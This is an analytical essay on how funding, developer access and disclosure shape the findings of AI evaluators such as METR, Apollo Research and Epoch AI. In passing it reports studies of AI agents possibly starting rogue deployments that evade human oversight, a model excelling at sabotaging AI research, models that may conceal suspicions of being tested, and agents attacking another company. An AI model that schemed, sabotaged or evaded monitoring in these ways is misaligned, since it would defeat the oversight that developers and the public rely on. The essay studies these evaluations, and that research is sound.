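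An ordinary employee's donation gives them little power over a nonprofit. If 200 employees each supply 0.1 percent of its income, none can credibly threaten it. But all 200 might stop giving at once if their company's shares collapsed or if a report angered the whole staff. METR's old limit on total donations from employees addressed this risk, but it allowed just under half of METR's income to come from them, which is a lot to risk on one industry.

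The main argument against accepting the gifts is that employees have a financial interest in good news about their company. Anthropic evidently takes this interest seriously. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they "would not be happy". Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums involved could make it harder to keep people committed to the company's mission.

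A pledge to give the shares away reduces this interest less than it seems to. The founders' pledge of $112 billion implies total holdings of about $140 billion. If a report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the holdings would lose $1.4 billion. The founders would personally lose $280 million of this, and the causes they intended to support would lose the other $1.12 billion. A founder who cares deeply about those causes might mind the loss to them more than the personal loss. A nonprofit that hopes for part of the money also has a reason to want the price to stay high.

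Barnes sold her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. A donor's shares are less troubling than an evaluator's, because a donor doesn't write the findings. But the donor may know the people who write them, and readers can't see what they say to each other.

For an evaluator, the argument against accepting these donations seems stronger than the argument for it, at least when the donors work for companies it tests. An evaluator mainly produces judgments that outsiders have to trust, and METR has enough other support to do without the money. A group that develops safety methods or campaigns for regulation has less to gain from a complete ban. It could reasonably accept small gifts from ordinary staff, refuse those from executives and limit the total.

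### PauseAI UK's screening of donors

PauseAI UK screens donors instead of banning employees of AI companies or investors in them. Some of its donors want to stay anonymous. A donor who works for an AI company, for example, might fear retaliation. Much of the funding available to the group depends on anonymity. It agrees to keep donors' names from the public but insists on knowing them itself.

PauseAI UK asks anyone donating more than £1,000 for their name, email address and country of residence, and checks whether they are under sanctions, politically exposed or notorious. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether the donor has major financial interests related to AI. Donors don't have to declare diversified holdings such as index funds. The group applies similar checks to people who recommend large gifts, because an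 adviser can have as much influence as a donor.

The board then decides whether to accept the money. A large AI holding usually doesn't disqualify a donor, but the gift must be unrestricted, and PauseAI UK will return it if the donor tries to influence its strategy. The group mainly worries about holdings that could give a donor a reason to prefer one strategy over another. An investor in OpenAI, for example, might want it to campaign against Anthropic alone. Someone betting on a fall in AI shares might pay for stronger warnings, as might an investor who thinks that talk of dangerous abilities makes the technology look valuable. A rule that covered only donors seeking leniency towards developers would miss these cases.

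This approach lets a small group accept money from sympathetic employees while still asking about their interests. Its weakness is that outsiders have to trust the board. All the board members are long-standing supporters of PauseAI, and the group has never paid any of them except the director. The lack of pay protects against personal gain, but supporters who urgently want the campaign to grow may find it hard to return a large gift. The public also can't check whether a donor answered the questions honestly.

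An evaluator could make its rules more consistent by asking every large donor about concentrated AI holdings, regardless of where the donor works, and refusing money from anyone with a major stake in a company it tests. Former employees and early investors would be subject to the same rule as developers' current employees. Under this rule, METR might have to give up some support it now accepts, including grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends and Tallinn funds.

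## Whether payment or control of access does more to shape findings

An evaluator that refuses all money linked to AI companies could still be unable to work without their help. Only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models, its internal data and the employees who can explain them. It can set conditions for this access whether or not it pays for the evaluation. How much a ban on developer money achieves therefore depends on how much these conditions affect what evaluators find and publish.

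Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example of repeat contracts works for free, but the developer invites it back as often as before. The evaluator has no fees to lose, but it would still lose three future assessments if it wrote a harsh report, each a chance to examine models that few outsiders ever see. Losing that access may also reduce its income, if donors support it because of that work.

### What a developer controls without paying

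The developer decides which version of a model an evaluator sees, when and for how long, even when the evaluator is a government body. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI later said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word, despite the institute's considerable technical expertise.

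A developer can also influence whether an outside review happens. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

Free tokens give a developer less power than confidentiality agreements do. An evaluator with enough donations can buy tokens, but an agreement can affect what its staff say long after a test is over. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that one company has nothing close to a certain capability. METR also warns them against confirming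 that it has no access to something, because outsiders could then work out what it does have. A METR researcher whose team had been refused a model would therefore have trouble mentioning the refusal in conversation.

A developer can control the text of a report through a right to redact particular information or a right of approval, which lets it hold up the whole text. OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

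Redactions can be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organization had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers can't check such a statement, but it is more useful than no statement because METR would damage its reputation if it proved false.

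### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best evidence of how access affects an evaluator that takes no payment. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) outlined a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into an industry-wide report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

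METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The work had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
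3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication, but none of them could block its release. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop, and it expected the risk to increase within months. The companies probably did not welcome these findings.

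The companies did have other protections. Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of any of its information. Since the private report came first, a company could have read METR's opinion of it and then left.

A company's silent exit could distort an industry-wide report. Suppose five companies join and one leaves after getting an alarming private report. The public report then covers four companies with acceptable results, and readers don't know that a fifth took part. There is no sign that this happened in the pilot, though there would be none if a company had left silently.

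The companies could also redact or anonymize their non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR's opening statement that it knew of no other important redactions can therefore be honest, but readers may still see less evidence for its claims than METR did.

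METR was unusually open about why it accepted these terms. It needed good relations with the companies, and this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. The same need made METR slower to resist redactions and led it to leave out some unflattering claims. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR considered the omitted claims weak and not very relevant, and a careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway. Avoiding comparisons probably harmed the public more than omitting these claims did. A regulator or business customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and a company that came last would have had a strong reason to improve.

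METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it changed them to please anyone. But no company paid for the work, so access alone was enough to produce these compromises.

One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That was clearly true of METR's first informal pilots, but it is less true now because companies have publicly promised to work with independent evaluators and few organizations have METR's experience. METR describes the pilot as giving it more editorial independence than any earlier outside evaluation. It improved its terms without charging anyone, which suggests that reputation gives an evaluator some bargaining power.

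### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work and found the evidence generally clear (METR, 2026).

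METR's next review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the argument relied on a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's most important objection was that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated research completely, and Anthropic's argument did not account for this.

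METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without this newer evidence.

Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision, and advised readers to use the first. This was a sensible precaution, because if METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have quietly corrected its mistakes and cited a milder review.

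METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, but METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out of the report. An evaluator can be completely free to criticize a document and still have little influence over what the public learns from it.

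On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report, after reading both the public and private versions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

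METR published this adverse finding about Anthropic's candour just before the company listed on the stock market. It is less clear that the finding hurt Anthropic commercially. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before, even if people worried about AI don't. Publishing it is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than publishing a finding that plainly threatened sales would be.

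### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In a larger study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

METR had far deeper access than in earlier work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys and documents, including some on how far AI could do research alone. They also interviewed about 15 employees, though some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. It did not pay METR but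 supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. In May, METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking this kind of partial speed-up.

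Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

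Readers lost a lot, because a sceptic could conclude from the remaining evidence that Anthropic had barely sped up. The main public measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case that it isn't allowed to make.

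Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

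The second reason is a good one for at least some of the evidence, but Anthropic alone decided which evidence it covered. A company hiding an embarrassing fact could give the same explanation as one protecting its trade secrets, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. Letting a government institute or a second evaluator read the full text and rule on disputed redactions would help, without giving useful details to competitors. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic.

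METR's three largest disclosures about its terms in 2026 can be compared directly.

| Work | What the company could do to the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Withhold approval of the report | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact its own information, or leave silently before approving any | Only redactions that METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
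| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That there were redactions, and that important findings depended on them |

METR was unpaid in every case, but the companies' control varied a great deal, so a reader who knew only about the lack of payment would have missed these differences. The comparison also suggests a trade-off between access and freedom to publish. METR saw much more at Anthropic than it had in the four-company pilot, but could publish less of what mattered most.

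### Adverse findings from a paid evaluator

Apollo Research generally charges for evaluations and specializes in testing models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If payment strongly discouraged criticism, Apollo's published findings would probably be mostly reassuring.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists findings by model, reports mixed results for OpenAI's models. In December 2025, Apollo judged GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to other recent models and unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. It later found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, scoring near-perfectly and beating Apollo's human baselines.

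Apollo also passed up a chance to interpret a result in OpenAI's favor. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 16 percent of samples that it might be undergoing a safety test, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI might have liked to present the drop as progress, because a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test can mislead evaluators. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the drop was "not an unambiguous improvement", since the model might have become less open about its suspicions.

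In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that Apollo had examined an early snapshot of the model and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version. It is unclear whether Anthropic paid for Apollo's evaluation, and Apollo didn't publish its rule about charging a fair price until six months later. If Anthropic did pay, the fee evidently didn't stop Apollo from giving advice that few developers would welcome.

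In February 2026, Apollo tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment, but Anthropic released the model anyway. Apollo's refusal caused no legal problem for Anthropic, unlike an accountant's refusal to give an opinion on a company's books.

METR's and Apollo's criticisms share a weakness as evidence. METR faulted Anthropic's argument in May but accepted its conclusion. Apollo advised against releasing one snapshot, and Anthropic released a different one. A much harder test would be a case where an evaluator advised against releasing a model, the developer still wanted to release it, and the advice was published in full.

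### Why the published cases cannot settle the question

Comparing the number of harsh reports from paid and unpaid evaluators would mean very little, because outsiders don't know what was left out. Suppose the public can see ten adverse findings from paid evaluators and ten from unpaid ones. The public record would look the same whether those were all the findings or the paid evaluators had produced 40 and developers had used their contracts to block 30.

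Developers also choose whom to invite. An evaluator they consider hostile may never get early access, so it has no findings to publish or suppress. Those that get access may be the ones whose methods or manners suit the companies, whether or not the companies pay them. A refusal of access can go as unnoticed as an evaluator's quiet exit, especially if the evaluator's own confidentiality rules discourage staff from mentioning the refusal.

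METR and Apollo also do different work. METR reviews companies' written arguments, where it could always find weak reasoning, while Apollo mostly tests how models behave, and some models behave well. An organization that refuses money may also attract stricter people, which would make its reports harsher even if the funding rule itself had no effect.

A better comparison would use the same evaluator on similar models, with and without a fee, much as the Gujarat researchers compared audit firms that worked under both systems. It would also help if AI evaluators and developers recorded each engagement in a public register before anyone knew the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A company could still leave an engagement partway through, but the public would be able to see that it had left.

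Existing evidence shows that payment and control of access can each influence findings without the other. Plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit to audits, yet auditors they chose and paid still produced false reports. METR's need for access affected the result of its pilot even though it took no payment.

For unreleased models, control of access probably shapes findings more than payment does at present. A fee may influence how an evaluator interprets its evidence, but the developer's terms determine what evidence it has and how much of it the public sees. Those terms also apply to every evaluator, including METR and the British government. Anthropic removed material from METR's November report, for example, and no rule about donations would have restored it.

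Control of access matters less once a model is released. Anyone can then test it, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, so the developer can no longer reward a friendly evaluator with exclusive access, and its remaining influence comes mostly from money. If new laws guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models, payment will matter more there too, and rules against accepting developers' money could become more valuable than they are today.

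### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research thinks the usual outside testing happens too late. It argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

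Apollo's principles for embedded evaluations centre on specific claims and public reports. For instance, a developer might claim publicly that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to copy itself to another computer. The evaluator would examine the evidence from inside the company, then tell the public whether it supported the claim. Such a specific claim is easier to judge than a general statement that a model is safe, and the developer would find it awkward to redact the evaluator's finding.

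In an essay of September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same. McCandlish has said that METR's study of acceleration began well before this commitment and is separate from it, although he called the study a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful.

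Embedding evaluators inside a developer reduces its control over what they see. An evaluator who can read internal discussions may notice a failed test that the company would never have included in a prepared file. The evaluator can also follow a model through training instead of receiving a finished version for four or five days.

Embedding an evaluator does much less to limit the developer's control over publication. An embedded evaluator learns more secrets, so the developer has more reasons to insist on redactions, as METR's November report showed. The developer can also end the arrangement, and losing employee-level access would hurt the evaluator more than losing an ordinary test account.

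Personal ties may also shape findings. An evaluator who spends months in the same office will probably make friends there, and may come to see problems as the staff see them. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate them partly for this reason. AI evaluators could rotate too, although a newcomer would need time to learn how the company works, and few people are qualified to take over.

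Apollo's four-month pilot with OpenAI, which dates from November 2026 and involves six evaluators, should show how Apollo's principles work in practice. It is unclear who pays for the pilot and who has the final say over what Apollo publishes. Under Apollo's norms, OpenAI would probably pay, but those norms don't include a right to publish. Apollo wants its embedded assessments to be public, so it would have to negotiate that right separately.

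Evaluations of Anthropic may allow a more useful comparison. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, while METR takes no payment. If both groups examined the same safeguards and published under the same terms, differences between their reports would be weak evidence about the effect of payment, because Accenture is a large consulting firm with many other clients and METR is a specialist nonprofit. That would still be better evidence than differences between reports on different companies written under different rules.

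### Whether evaluations help the companies anyway

Some critics think a larger problem than payment is that evaluation mainly benefits AI companies, no matter who funds it. They say donors and taxpayers cover the cost of expert testing, while the companies get to present respected evaluators as partners and remain free to release whatever they like. Several would rather spend the money on campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

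The critics also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone acts, a company can proceed whenever the evidence is unclear. The critics think the company should have to show that its work is safe. They see the evaluators' calm, technical reports as part of the problem, because officials may take a lack of alarm to mean that there is no emergency.

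METR answers that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to check what developers are doing about the risks. It writes that this depends on visibility into AI development and on independent institutions that can analyse what they find. Supporters add that a legislature can more easily require safety tests if people already know how to carry them out. A legal duty to manage a risk is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a company has met it, and Apollo warns that poor access could undermine existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

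Critics are right that a bad result often has no automatic consequence, but wrong that evaluators still stay silent. METR president Chris Painter and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn both testified before the US Senate on September 30, 2026. Hobbhahn said that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

METR's November study also put pressure on Anthropic to act. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models improve. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, so this doesn't fully answer the critics,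 but outsiders could hardly have raised the question so precisely without METR's access.

No change in funding would resolve the objection about the burden of proof. A developer that paid the full price through an independent pool could still ignore the results and advertise that it had been tested. Only a rule about what happens after a bad result would change this, such as a law banning release until the developer has answered an evaluator's objections.

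Until such a law exists, evaluators can at least refuse poor terms. An evaluator, paid or unpaid, that insists on the right to publish will lose some work if a competitor accepts less. Common minimum terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for weaker ones. METR and Transluce both contributed to the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, despite their different approaches to funding. Organizations that disagree about fees can still agree to refuse assessments whose findings the developer may suppress.

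## What organizations disclose, and how disclosure affects trust

A contract with a developer can prevent an organization from disclosing the developer's payment as well as its own findings. In 2024, a contract with OpenAI barred Epoch AI from saying publicly who had paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch now publishes much more about its clients and has since run its own test of the OpenAI model at the centre of the dispute.

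### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished math problems. A model may have seen published problems and their answers during training, so a high score can reflect memory more than ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and earlier models could solve no more than 2 percent of them.

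Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a "holdout" set of 50.
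- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for this permission before its November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. So for about six weeks, readers could reasonably believe that FrontierMath was a nonprofit's private test. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not disclose there that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to solutions.

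In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to take part if they had known. A company can use hard, unseen problems to find out which of its experimental models is improving, so mathematicians who thought they were helping outsiders monitor AI may have helped a developer build it.

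Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In a later statement, Epoch took more of the blame. OpenAI's terms had kept its name from the public, but they had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch communicated this poorly, so many of them didn't know.

Besiroglu wrote that Epoch "should have pushed harder" for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked.

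*'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI to reveal its arrangements with Epoch and any competitive advantage it had gained. OpenAI could run the test privately as often as it liked, while its rivals had no such access. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used them to guide the development of o3, but outsiders could not check either statement.

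Epoch designed the holdout set partly to address this doubt. Epoch can compare a model's score on the 50 holdout problems with its score on the others. A much lower score on the holdout would suggest that the model had benefited from solutions OpenAI could see.

Fifty problems are enough to detect only a large difference. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would solve 12 or 13 on average, but it could easily solve anywhere from 7 to 18 by chance. OpenAI also has the text of the holdout problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, though there is no evidence that it has.

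The holdout also wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's apology described the holdout as already allowing independent checks, but Epoch's statement says Epoch was still finalizing it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

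OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result, which showed the model solving about 10 percent of the problems. Headlines compared this with OpenAI's December figure, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, called the discrepancy a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

The two figures come from different tests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 scored over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power spent on each problem. The version OpenAI released used less computing power, according to BusinessGhana. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch later found, but it received far less attention.

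A separate test supports the explanation that the model had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December version on the foundation's own reasoning benchmark. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath can't explain that drop, because the foundation used a different benchmark.

Epoch tested the model on 290 problems from a February 2025 version of FrontierMath, and thought OpenAI might have used 180 from a November 2024 version. OpenAI may also have given the model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps.

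A rough calculation suggests that the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. At 25.2 percent, o3 would have solved about 45 of the 180 older problems. If the newer set of 290 included all of those, the same model in the same settings should have scored about 16 percent even if it failed every added problem. Epoch's result was about 10 percent, or 29 problems. Unless Epoch had removed or changed many of the older problems, the model, its computing power or its scaffolding must account for part of the difference.

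Epoch's test shows that people using the released model should not have expected it to perform as well as OpenAI's headline figure suggested, but not that OpenAI trained on the problems or invented its score. Epoch could publish this useful result because the contract left it free to test any model.

Publishing the low score is also modest evidence of Epoch's independence, since OpenAI had commissioned more problems from it by then. But Epoch had just faced a public dispute over its relationship with OpenAI, so hiding the score would have seriously risked its reputation. Publishing an unfavorable result that nobody was waiting for would have been stronger evidence.

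Epoch AI has also compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Most of the scores closely matched, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. The comparison covered models released from 2023 to 2025, but only the best-performing model from each developer that Epoch had also tested. It shows that developers generally reported what their models scored, but it can't detect whether a model had seen the questions in training, because that would raise both scores.

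### What Epoch publishes now

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page listed donations of $70,000 or more, usually with the amount. The listed donations since 2022 total about $50 million, including about $48 million from Coefficient Giving. Readers can therefore see how heavily Epoch depends on one donor.

The page is less informative about paid work. It names clients, projects and years, but gives no prices, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The page lists the following work for frontier developers:

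| Developer | Work listed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath | 2024/25 |
| OpenAI | Audit of FrontierMath's data | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report | 2024/25 |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
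| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |

This list would have answered contributors' first question in January 2025, which was whether a developer was involved. It doesn't show what Google DeepMind and OpenAI could each see when Google DeepMind engaged Epoch to evaluate a product on a benchmark whose original problems belong to OpenAI. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI had any say in which problems Epoch corrected or removed in the audit. Epoch may explain these details in its publications on each project, but the funding page has only short descriptions.

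The missing prices make it hard to judge how much Epoch depends on developers. Epoch lists about $26.7 million in donations for 2026. If OpenAI paid $100,000 in total for its two projects that year, those fees would be less than half a percent of the donations and fees combined. If it paid $5 million, they would be about 16 percent. Both amounts are hypothetical, but the page is consistent with either. Epoch says only that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

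Because the $30,000 threshold applies to each engagement, a company could pay for five projects at $29,000 each without appearing on the list. There is no sign that Epoch has split contracts to avoid disclosure. Publishing a yearly total for each client would reveal such payments.

When choosing projects, Epoch looks for full editorial independence and public release, among other things. It accepts exceptions to public release, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It makes a firmer commitment to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Disclosing data access agreements matters most after the FrontierMath controversy, because OpenAI's access to the solutions caused at least as much anger as its funding.

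The page also mentions a conflict of interest unrelated to clients, which is that Epoch invests part of its diversified portfolio in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch argues that the gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organization that studies AI's growth, but some of its findings could affect how investors value those companies. Epoch can't resolve this by recusal, as Apollo Research does when an employee owns shares, because the organization itself holds the stocks. It could reduce the concern by publishing the proportion of its reserves in AI stocks, or by not investing in developers whose models it tests.

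### How five organizations compare

The table compares what five organizations tell the public about payments. An organization marked "unclear" may still publish the information in individual reports or other documents, so the label doesn't mean that it is concealing something.

| | Epoch AI | METR | Apollo Research | FAR.AI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of payers | Donors and clients above its thresholds | Donors, and companies that supply tokens | Investors, and developers whose models it has tested | Major donors; clients unclear | Names Vitalik Buterin as the source of its endowment |
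| Amounts | Most listed donations; no client fees | Total of new commitments in August 2026 | Unclear | Total commitments in 2025; no developer fees | Totals in tax returns and audited accounts |
| Developers' share of revenue | No figure | None, since it takes no money from them | Unclear | Promised; no figure on its policy page | None, under its donation rule |
| Value of free tokens | Unclear | No value given | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
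| Notice inside each report | Promises to disclose sponsorship | Yes, for conflicts it hasn't removed | Unclear | Promises to identify work informed by paid consulting | Unclear |
| Contract terms | Main terms for FrontierMath | Main access terms in several reports | General norms | General policy | Unclear |

Epoch discloses the most about its clients, while METR discloses more about how a developer could affect a particular report. METR's approach is probably more useful to someone who reads only one evaluation. Few people who see a benchmark score in the news will look up the evaluator's funding page, and a page listing dozens of projects may not show which payments matter for that score.

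FAR.AI promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from developers, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, doesn't give that figure. The page links to FAR.AI's tax returns (Form 990s) for 2022, 2023 and 2024. These list income from services separately from donations, which can help outsiders estimate the most that consulting could have brought in. They don't normally identify each customer, so FAR.AI would have to calculate the developers' share itself. It is unclear whether FAR.AI has published this figure elsewhere.

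Even the promised figure would only partly show whether FAR.AI is keeping to its 10 percent cap. The cap covers all revenue from for-profit AI developers and from charities acting on their behalf, while the promise covers only consulting. Suppose FAR.AI earned 6 percent of its revenue from consulting for developers and received another 5 percent as a gift from a developer's charity. The published share would be 6 percent, but the total of 11 percent would exceed the cap. Publishing both numbers would solve this.

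METR can report that none of its funding comes from AI developers, but this leaves out the free tokens they have given it. METR names companies that have supplied tokens, and it could also publish how many it used and what they would have cost at public prices. For example, ten billion tokens at $5 per million would cost $50,000. Unreleased models have no public price, so for those METR would have to report the number of tokens or use the price of a similar model.

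### Standards for disclosure

Researchers have begun to write common rules that would cover such cases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments in which some participants use AI and others don't. It recommends that researchers report all money and in-kind support, including access to AI companies' models, and flag any support from a company whose product they are evaluating. Most of the organizations in the table would have to disclose more about their tokens to meet this standard.

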